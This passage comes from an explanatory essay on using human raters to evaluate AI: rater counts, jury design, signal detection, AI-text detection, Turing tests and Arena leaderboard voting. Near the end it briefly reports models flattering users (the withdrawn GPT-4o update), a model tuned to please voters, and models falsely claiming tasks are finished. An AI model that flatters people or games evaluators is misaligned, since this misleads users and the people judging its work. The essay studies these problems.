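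They also simulated two models. Model A gave each answer with the same probability as the human raters. Model B did the same with some random noise added, so A was better by design. The researchers checked how many ratings it took for a statistical test to detect the difference, trying totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item.

The result depended mostly on how they compared the models with people. One method, accuracy, reduced each set of answers to its most common answer and counted how often the model's matched the raters'. Another, called total variation, compared the full spread of answers. The table shows the smallest budget that revealed the difference when 30% of model B's answer probabilities came from noise, and the number of ratings per item that worked best within it:

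| Dataset | Most common answer | Full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

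Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A labels it toxic 70% of the time, and model B does so 64% of the time. With hundreds of answers from each, the most common answer is "toxic" for the people and for both models, so both models get perfect accuracy when scored against the majority vote. Comparing the full spread of answers shows that B is off by 6 percentage points, and extra ratings make that gap easier to see.

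Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that researchers often need more than ten. That advice applies to measuring the range of opinion. When the goal was only to match the majority's answer, using one or two raters per item and more items mostly worked better in their simulations.

At 120 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only about eight items. That was enough in the simulation because noise could affect model B's answers to any item. A real chatbot may handle insults well and fail on medical questions, and a test with eight items could easily miss the failure. Each simulated model also answered an item as many times as there were raters, so some of the benefit of adding raters may have come from sampling the models more often. Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to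 collect new ratings to check their results. The simulations are good evidence against relying on three raters to measure a divided public, but developers shouldn't copy the exact numbers.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), a companion study by the same team, covers ratings on a scale. It found that even with 1,000 items, separating two models by their average distance from the mean human score required at least 25 raters per item. When the researchers instead counted how often each model came closer to that score, adding items helped more than adding raters. If one model is off by 0.10 on an item and the other by 0.12, a slightly different set of raters might change the 0.10 to 0.11, but the first model is still closer.

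The study's 25,000 ratings are far more than the 1,000 that were often enough in *Forest vs Tree*. The two studies used different kinds of ratings and different amounts of noise, and smaller differences between models take more data to detect. The companion study treats every rating as independent, but in practice the same person rates many items. An unusually strict rater affects the ratings of all those items, so real panels may need more raters than the simulation suggests.

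### Choosing the jury openly

A majority vote gives the most influence to whichever group supplied the most raters. Reweighting can make a panel match the public, but sometimes a developer wants certain people to have more say than their share of the population would give them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that makes this choice explicit.

Their system learns from the individual ratings in a dataset rather than from majority labels. They used Deepak Kumar's toxicity data, in which five people scored each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 to 4. The system works in four steps:

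1. The system learns to predict how each rater would score a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's earlier scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. A developer fills the seats of a jury, for example by giving six of 12 seats to women and four of those six to Black women.
3. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's score and averages the scores within each jury.
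4. It reports the median of those averages as the verdict, along with how much the juries differed.

A developer can also have the system find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. The developer can also vary the jury's makeup by subject. For example, a news site might reserve four seats for women when a comment appears under an article about women's rights.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original rater pool's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

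The system predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, which the actual people never see. Its predictions missed a rater's actual score by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicted one score for everybody. Drawing many juries protects the verdict against odd predictions about a few people, but not against a mistake the system makes about nearly everyone. The simulation also leaves out deliberation, in which real jurors can change one another's minds.

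Giving a group seats on a jury doesn't guarantee that it will affect the verdict. If three of 12 jurors belong to the group that a comment attacks, and only those three object, a majority vote still allows the comment. A developer who wants the group's objection to be enough to reject the comment has to give the group more than half the seats or let a minority of jurors do so.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

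All of these methods assume that each rater has one answer, but a rater may think that two answers are reasonable. "Nice work, genius" is friendly between some people and an insult between others, and a rater who sees only those three words can't tell which it is. The instructions may also define "toxic" too loosely for the rater to decide.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of handling such items: *forced choice*, where the rater has to pick one answer, and a *response set*, where the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

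Suppose that, of 100 raters, 30 think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 40 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 think both are. If raters must choose one label and the last group splits evenly, 45 vote "toxic" and 55 vote "not toxic". If that whole group chooses "not toxic", the vote is 30 to 70. The second vote makes the comment look much safer, even though the raters hold the same opinions in both cases. With response sets, 60 raters would mark "toxic" as reasonable and 70 would mark "not toxic" as reasonable.

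A researcher can't work out from the forced votes which answers each rater thought fit, because a 45 to 55 split could also come from 100 raters who were each certain. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal those sets of answers only if the form specifies what raters should do when several answers fit, for example by offering a "maybe" option for that case.

Response sets also let developers separate what raters think from what to do about it. A children's app might block any comment that at least half the raters consider possibly toxic, including this one. A forum for adults might allow it and block only comments that most raters consider definitely toxic.

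The way raters handle such items can also distort checks on automated judges. When people and a language model resolve the same doubt differently, they may seem to disagree even when they share the same view. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, judges selected using forced-choice checks performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

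However, the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values. Their results show how serious the problem could be, but not how often real raters find two answers reasonable. They suggest measuring this by asking raters for both a forced choice and all the answers they find reasonable on a small part of the data. In their experiments, 100 such pairs were enough to correct most of the distortion.

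### What low agreement shows

Researchers usually summarise disagreement with a coefficient such as kappa. A low value shows that one rater's answer is a poor substitute for another's, so a label from one or two people could easily have been different with other raters. It doesn't show why raters disagree, or that the panel's combined result is useless.

Kappa can be low simply because one answer is rare. Suppose two raters check 100 replies and disagree on eight, each flagging four that the other accepts. If they both accept 90 replies and both flag two, they agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only about 0.29, because two people who accept nearly everything would often agree by chance. If they instead both accept 46 and both flag 46, they still agree 92% of the time, but kappa is 0.84.

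The average of a large panel can also be stable when individual raters agree poorly. If the correlation between two raters' scores across items is *r*, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *k* similar raters is

*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If individual raters correlate with each other at *r* = 0.2, which most researchers would consider poor, the averages of two panels of 20 would still correlate at about 0.83. That makes the panel reliable, but errors shared by all the raters would also raise this correlation.

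Whether disagreement among raters is a fault depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll distinguish between counting something visible, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document, and making judgments that draw on people's beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. If raters disagree about the count, someone has miscounted, but if they disagree about the remark, they may all have read it carefully. Some tasks fall in between because their instructions are clear but some items are ambiguous, such as saying what a blurry picture shows.

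Even on the most personal questions, some disagreement comes from tiredness or confusion. Having the same people rate some items again can help separate this from real differences of opinion. The ratings are noisy if people contradict their own earlier answers, but people who repeat their answers and still differ from one another probably hold different standards, as the psychiatrists did.

Pushing for agreement among raters can make a measurement less valid. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television programmes by violence, using rules designed to make raters agree. The raters did agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic household accidents, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

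## When raters cannot tell outputs apart

No method of combining votes helps if raters can't perceive the difference they are voting on. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to measure how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. It separates this skill from a habit of giving one answer, and it helps researchers work out how many judgments they need before concluding that people can't tell the difference.

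### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose raters read articles one at a time and say whether an AI wrote each one. Labeling an AI-written article as AI is a *hit*, and labeling a human-written article as AI is a *false alarm*. The hit rate means little by itself, because a rater who labels every article as AI has a hit rate of 100%.

The theory assumes that each article gives the rater an impression of how machine-like it is. These impressions vary, so they form two bell curves of equal width, one for human articles and one for AI articles. The rater answers "AI" whenever the impression passes a cutoff. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

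*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). If raters can only guess, *d′* is zero.

The position of the cutoff is the rater's *bias*. An unbiased rater with a *d′* of 1 correctly identifies 69% of AI articles and mislabels 31% of human ones as AI. A suspicious rater with the same *d′* might identify 93% of AI articles but mislabel 69% of human ones. The suspicious rater looks better at spotting AI only when the human articles are left out of the scoring.

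Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to judge whether a human or AI wrote each of 60 articles, half of which were by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing had an average hit rate of 56.7% and a false-alarm rate of about 52%, for a *d′* of about 0.1. The five who often did had rates of 92.7% and about 4%, for a *d′* of about 3.2. The two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5.

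Researchers can also show raters one human text and one AI text and ask which is which. The rater then compares two impressions, each of which varies, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. An unbiased rater is therefore right with probability

*p* = Φ(*d′*/√2),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

### How many judgments a small difference needs

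Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm of their own. For a choice between two items, the number of independent judgments they need is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)².

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Correct answers | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76.0% | about 26 |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | about 100 |
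| 0.2 | 55.6% | about 620 |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | about 2,470 |

Halving a small *d′* roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Researchers need even more if the same person makes many of them, because those judgments aren't independent.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports a difference of this size from an experiment. All the writers could use the same chatbot, but the researchers warned some of them that software would check their text for AI. Judges then saw a text from each group and picked the one that seemed human. Over 1,999 comparisons, they picked the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time, clearly above chance. With only 100 comparisons, the researchers would have missed an effect of that size about nine times in ten.

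### Failing to find a difference

Studies with far fewer judgments often conclude that people can't tell outputs apart. Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and decides which is the person. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They decided in advance that it would pass if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed.

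Under that rule, passing is easier in a small study. Among judges who made a choice, the 90% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 38% to 65%, so they may have been guessing, or they may have been skilled enough to be right almost two-thirds of the time.

An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence for the claim that raters can't tell outputs apart. Researchers decide beforehand what range of accuracy counts as close enough to chance, such as 45% to 55%. They then run two tests, each at the 5% level, to rule out an accuracy of 45% or less and an accuracy of 55% or more. They can rule out both only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits. If raters are guessing, about 860 independent judgments give an 80% chance of ruling out both. With limits of 48% and 52%, the same chance requires about 5,350 judgments.

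A study that collects many judgments can still miss a difference if almost all of them concern one kind of item. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news passages, found no significant difference between the ratings of human and machine writing, and concluded that people "cannot reliably tell". But about 98% of the passages came from language models. If the judgments followed the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, and the study had roughly an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The published figures are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people who each rated at least five passages would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

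### Noticing a difference and reading it backwards

Accuracy near 50% can also hide differences that raters notice but misinterpret. In 23 rounds of the Finnish test, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. ChatGPT itself had written the model's instructions, which were to chat casually and not too perfectly. Judges did better when they asked about memories and tastes or probed the known limits of language models. Their good and bad strategies partly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was close to chance.

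The best-known recent Turing test produced a stronger version of this pattern. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had nearly 500 people chat with a person and a model at the same time and then choose the human. The chats lasted five minutes, or 15 in a replication. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person. The result first appeared in 2025 and then in a journal in 2026.

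If the interrogators had been unable to tell the model from a human, they would have been right about half the time. They were right only 27% of the time, which corresponds to a *d′* of about −0.9, so they detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. People often cite this result as proof that the model was indistinguishable from a human, but Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which the interrogators chose as the human 56% of the time, came closer to that.

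The models did much worse without instructions to play a character. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. A Turing test therefore measures a model, its prompt and a set of judges together. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

Lay readers also do worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people without expertise in poetry ten poems each, some by famous poets and some by ChatGPT in those poets' styles. The readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence.

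Readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, a rate very unlikely to result from guessing. If their errors were independent, then by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote of 101 such readers would be right only about 25% of the time.

### Faces, voices, pictures and music

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to distinguish AI content from human content. Only eight of the 34 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%: all three for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

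The result for text is weaker than it looks. Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters rather than the number of judgments, and more than half of the text studies had fewer than 25 raters. In one of them, two people identified AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result doesn't count as better than chance because the margin of error for two raters is very large. Counting raters makes sense for estimating how well people in general would do, but it means a very small study can't show that its raters beat chance, however accurate they are.

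The studies of voices and images vary a good deal:

- Korean listeners told human and AI voices apart in 75.4% of trials, although there were only 36 of them.
- In one study of faces, 166 American adults identified AI-generated faces less often than chance would predict. In another, 250 adults were right about 61% of the time, and some were consistently better than others.
- A group of 104 adults recognised 63.7% of AI-generated photographs, but only 29% of those made with the image generator FLUX.1-dev.
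- Children aged six to ten performed at or below chance on pictures of objects, art and faces, and significantly worse than adults.

The 29% for FLUX is a hit rate, so its meaning depends on the false alarm rate, which is the share of real photographs that people called AI. If that was also 29%, people couldn't tell FLUX images from real photographs. If it was 45%, they found the generated images more convincing than the real ones.

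Headline figures about AI music should also be compared with chance. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos announced that 97% of 9,000 people had failed to tell AI songs from human ones in a test with three tracks. If passing meant getting all three right, a guesser would fail 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The listeners did badly, but a 97% failure rate is much less striking compared with 87.5% than with 50%.

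Laboratory tests may also overstate how often people recognise AI in ordinary life, because participants know to look for it. In a small conversation study included in Ramos's review, accuracy was 85% among people who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI and 52% among those who didn't.

### When the difference exists but raters miss it

If raters do no better than chance, the outputs may contain no clue to their source, or the raters may be missing the clues. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities. They collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. They kept only correct answers, so raters couldn't identify the source from its mistakes. Each of 3,824 people then saw one human answer and one AI answer. Half had to pick the AI's answer, and half the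 human's.

The researchers calculated *d′* without the √2 adjustment for paired choices. The table shows their figures, the approximate percentage of correct answers each implies, and the results when the GPT models acted as judges:

| Judge and task | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People picking the AI | 1.36 (75%) | 0.77 (65%) |
| People picking the human | 1.10 (71%) | 0.27 (55%) |
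| Same GPT model picking the AI | 0.79 (65%) | 2.09 (85%) |
| Same GPT model picking the human | −1.11 (29%) | 2.01 (84%) |

People found GPT-5 much harder to recognise than GPT-4, but its answers still differed from human ones. A simple statistical model using 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, told GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were somewhat more like human ones than GPT-4's, but people's accuracy fell much more than the model's.

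Raters still treated long answers as a sign of AI. That had worked for GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers were no longer noticeably longer than human ones. GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors were more useful clues. Comparing the raters with the statistical model is a little unfair to them, since the model learned from labelled examples, while each rater made a single judgment without feedback.

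The wording of the task mattered too. People were better at identifying GPT-5's answer than the person's, even though identifying one of two answers also identifies the other. A researcher who had asked only for the human answer, and had asked 100 people instead of 960, would probably have reported that nobody could tell the answers apart.

### Whether skilled detectors can keep up

Some people do learn to recognize AI text. After their first experiment, Russell and colleagues gave the five frequent users four more sets of 60 articles. These included text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-Pro, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or disguised to seem more human. Across all 300 articles, including those from the first experiment, the group's majority vote was wrong only once. The five noticed overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.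 People with little experience wrongly treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

One of these five had scored almost perfectly in a first trial, and the researchers then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so the five aren't a random sample of heavy users. Their skill also didn't always carry over to a new model. One of them caught at least 86% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets but only 16.7% of those by o1-Pro, and none once the researchers had disguised them. That person had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

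Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary people can learn to recognize AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites work in which training raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, to only about 55%. But in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Czech speakers who were told after each choice whether they were right became significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their performance better. Many had at first wrongly expected AI text to be stiff and hard to read.

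Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that experience still helped with GPT-5. People who used chatbots more often were better at picking out its answers, and relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length. That advantage disappeared when they had to pick the human's answer.

The newest models still leave clues in their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested language models as detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. This doesn't show that a person could do as well. Russell and colleagues' experts did well on text from 2024 models, so before relying on such experts now, a developer should test them on labelled text from current models, and repeat the test when a new model comes out.

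### Digital forgeries

When a standard requires that outputs be indistinguishable, raters' failure to tell them apart is the relevant result. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), for example, an image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic picture.

A prosecutor has to prove that people can't tell the fake from genuine photographs, so a survey that finds no significant difference is weak evidence. An equivalence test would be stronger, but the act doesn't specify how small the difference must be. The test should also be one-sided. A fake that viewers accept as real more often than genuine photographs isn't strictly indistinguishable from them, but it would be absurd to acquit the forger for that reason.

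Such a survey would also require showing an intimate fake to hundreds of strangers, which would repeat the harm to the person depicted. Researchers could instead test harmless pictures from the same generator to learn what it can do, but a jury would still have to judge the particular image.

### Chatbots that are obviously AI

A company that claims its chatbot is obviously an AI, and therefore needs no notice, has a weaker case when people cannot tell the chatbot from a human. The European Commission accepts the claim only where almost no doubt remains, and it acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to know whether they are dealing with a human. A natural-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person makes the claim harder to defend.

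A company that tests the claim needs to measure false alarms as well as hits. Suppose 96 of 100 users say that a helpdesk chatbot is an AI, but 90 of 100 say the same about the company's human staff. The *d′* is then only about 0.5, and most users are reporting a general suspicion of helpdesks. The test should also use the real interface and avoid telling people to watch for AI, because a warning can make them much better at spotting it.

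### Comparisons of quality

If raters can't tell two answers apart, asking which is better produces noise. With 100 raters who choose at random, one answer will win by at least 55 to 45 about 37% of the time. A developer who always picks the winner will often be picking by luck. Letting raters declare a tie helps, and so does showing some pairs twice in reversed order to see whether they choose the same answer.

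A larger panel can detect a very small difference, but the developer should first decide whether a difference that small matters. If it takes 2,470 judgments to tell two models apart, few users will notice which one they are using. The developer could then choose the cheaper model if it is equally accurate and safe, which this comparison doesn't test.

Raters who can't identify the source of two outputs may still be able to tell the outputs apart. The poetry readers couldn't identify the AI poems, yet they had clear preferences. A quality comparison can therefore work even when raters can't tell which output came from an AI. Researchers should ask raters directly whether they perceive a difference in the quality being compared, instead of inferring it from their guesses about authorship.

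### When the question is who made it

Whether an AI wrote an essay doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the essay. When raters do little better than chance, their votes are poor evidence of who wrote it, and a false accusation of using AI can do serious harm.

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. A reader with the same hit and false-alarm rates as Russell and colleagues' inexperienced raters would catch 57 of the AI essays and wrongly accuse about 5,150 students. A detector that matched Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy in Desai and colleagues' main test would catch 97 and wrongly accuse about one student.

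The university shouldn't count on that figure, though. Carbon flagged as AI 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled human. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, but if none were, the same rate would mean about 50 wrongly accused students. One of the paper's authors also works for Pangram, whose detector matched Carbon's results.

Detectors, like people, can fail to recognize text from new models. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. The researchers' own detectors also did worse on these models, but improved clearly after retraining on 1,150 passages from them. A detector therefore needs regular testing on the kind of text it will be used on.

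Provenance marks avoid guesswork by recording a file's origin when it is created. Loth and colleagues recommend cryptographic records, which software can check for tampering. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. Viewers can't see these marks, so the Commission doesn't accept them as a substitute for the visible label on a deep fake. A missing mark also proves little, because people can remove marks or use a generator that never adds them. Even a valid mark doesn't show whether a picture's caption is true.

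A university has to choose its own rule for how much AI help is too much, because neither marks nor detectors can settle that question. Desai and colleagues counted human writing as AI prose even if a model had only lightly edited it. In one set of documents, those light edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies a higher threshold. A university could reasonably ask students and teachers what they consider fair before using software to detect violations.

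It could also stop relying on authorship where that isn't the real concern. Ramos argues that admissions staff should value a personal statement for the checkable facts it gives about the applicant rather than for its polish. Applicants who could afford professional editors had an advantage long before chatbots, and readers couldn't reliably detect that help either.

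## When raters cannot tell whether an output is correct

Raters may see a clear difference between two answers and strongly prefer one without knowing which is correct. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings to AI developers, gives an example from a public voting site. One chatbot claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, and the other correctly said that the sizes were different. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, but the voter chose the first answer.

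A minute of arithmetic would have settled that question. Lay raters rarely have such an easy check for advice about drug interactions or tax law, so they judge by what they can see, such as whether an answer reads smoothly, goes into detail, sounds confident or agrees with them. These clues can be useful. People who know a subject can usually say more about it, and *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier research, found that patients often valued the extra detail in AI answers. But a language model can write a long, fluent answer even when it is wrong.

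A preference for length helps only if correct answers tend to be longer. Suppose voters who can't check the facts pick the longer of two answers 70% of the time. If the correct answer is longer in 60% of pairs, they will pick it 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If it is longer in only 40% of pairs, they will pick it 46% of the time. Adding voters who share the habit will then make the majority wrong more often.

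### Citations that support nothing

Citations should help raters judge correctness by letting them check the sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AI models that search the web. Voters tended to choose longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209), where a coefficient of zero would mean no relation to winning the vote.

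A language model also checked, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters favoured both almost equally. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Still, the result would be surprising if most voters had opened the cited pages.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can spot without opening the sources. Judging a source's quality takes more knowledge, and *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant preference for answers that cited higher-quality news outlets.

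Voters on SciArena, a site for questions about scientific literature, did better. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations and that the coefficient for length was only 0.141. People who ask such questions may know the literature well enough to notice when a citation doesn't fit.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and in October 2026 investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

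Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. If models A and B have scores *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the predicted probability that A wins is

*P* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring model. With a 100-point lead, the higher-scoring model should win 64% of the votes that produce a winner.

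A model gains points whenever a voter prefers its answer, even if both answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated that the average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Rejections didn't become less common as ratings rose, partly because voters had become harder to please.

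### What style adjustment changes

Arena's researchers have long known that voters reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the calculation. In their version, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is

*β*ₐ − *β*ᵦ + *γz*,

where the two *β*s are the models' strengths, *z* measures a difference in style and *γ* shows how much that difference affects votes. For length, they divide the difference between the two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (units of text roughly the size of a short word) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. They also counted headings, lists and bold text.

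Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, but only because it writes longer answers. The ordinary method scores A about 70 points higher. The adjusted method attributes the advantage to length and gives the models equal scores.

When Arena's researchers applied the method to models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had a far larger effect than formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone.

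The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. A model that shows its working on a maths problem writes longer answers and probably makes fewer mistakes, and the calculation can't separate the effects of length and accuracy on its success. The method also involves no fact-checking. If both answers about the cake pans had been equally long and formatted alike, the adjustment would have left the vote for the wrong one unchanged.

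### The dispute over Arena

Surge examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters skim, don't check facts and reward bold text and emojis. It also describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard, which answered "what time is it?" with formatted options and emojis but no time. Surge has a commercial interest in this argument, because its paid ratings compete with Arena's free votes.

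Miroyan and colleagues got a more favourable result in a small check of Search Arena. Three experts compared 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time when ties were left out, where random voting would give 50%. Some of the remaining disagreement could be legitimate, since the person who asked a question knows best what they wanted. But on factual questions, that level of agreement means wrong answers could often win.

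In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites their further finding that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the companies behind the closed models more data to learn from.

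Arena replied that its policy on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It said the critics' figure of 100 or more extra points came from a simulation with arbitrary settings. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points through luck, enough to win 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. That advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena also promised to mark the scores of some heavily tested models as provisional until those models had 2,000 fresh votes.

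That is a good answer to the charge that companies win by luck, but it is less convincing on tuning. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a real improvement in the model, but the model may only have become better at pleasing voters. If the best of 50 versions wins because it sounds more certain, its advantage will probably persist with new voters.

High Arena scores reflect more than charm, though. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, looked for replies that comforted people instead of helping them. One user had lost a job, had two months of savings and asked what to do first. A reply that only told the user to take time and call friends would fail, while one that also mentioned filing for unemployment benefits would do better. In scenarios with a practical obstacle, failure rates ranged from 0% to 37.7% across models. Among the 15 models with Arena scores,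 those with higher scores failed less often (a correlation of −0.706). This doesn't show that voters noticed the missing help, because more capable models may do better on both measures.

Arena has since added a ranking for behaviour that a quick reading may not reveal. According to IT之家, the ranking covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task.

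### Trust in wrong medical and legal advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) had 300 people without medical expertise rate answers from doctors on a healthcare website and answers from a language model. Physicians had labelled each AI answer as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about as highly as the doctors'.

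The 2026 study *But it sounded confident* found people more discerning. Inaccurate chatbot advice significantly reduced their trust, and accuracy mattered more than any other factor the researchers varied. The two studies used different medical problems, and lay people will catch more errors when the advice contradicts common knowledge than when it names the wrong drug.

The second study also tested whether a confident tone raised trust, and found little effect. But participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when the researchers had made it tentative, so the experiment may have compared two answers that both sounded confident. If so, it is weak evidence about whether confidence misleads people. Disclaimers didn't reliably make people more willing to seek a second opinion.

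In experiments published in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues found that lay people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from lawyers. The researchers didn't compare correct advice with wrong advice, so the finding shows a preference but not whether people's trust was misplaced.

### Answers that agree with the rater

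Raters are especially likely to be misled by answers that agree with them, because an answer that repeats a rater's mistake looks correct to that rater. Ariel and Laban cite work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that traced flattery in AI models to human raters who reward agreement. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal conflicts found the same preference for agreement in people asking for advice about their own lives.

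Human approval has misled developers too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that people in trials had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. Training a model on human approval can make people more likely to approve of its wrong answers.

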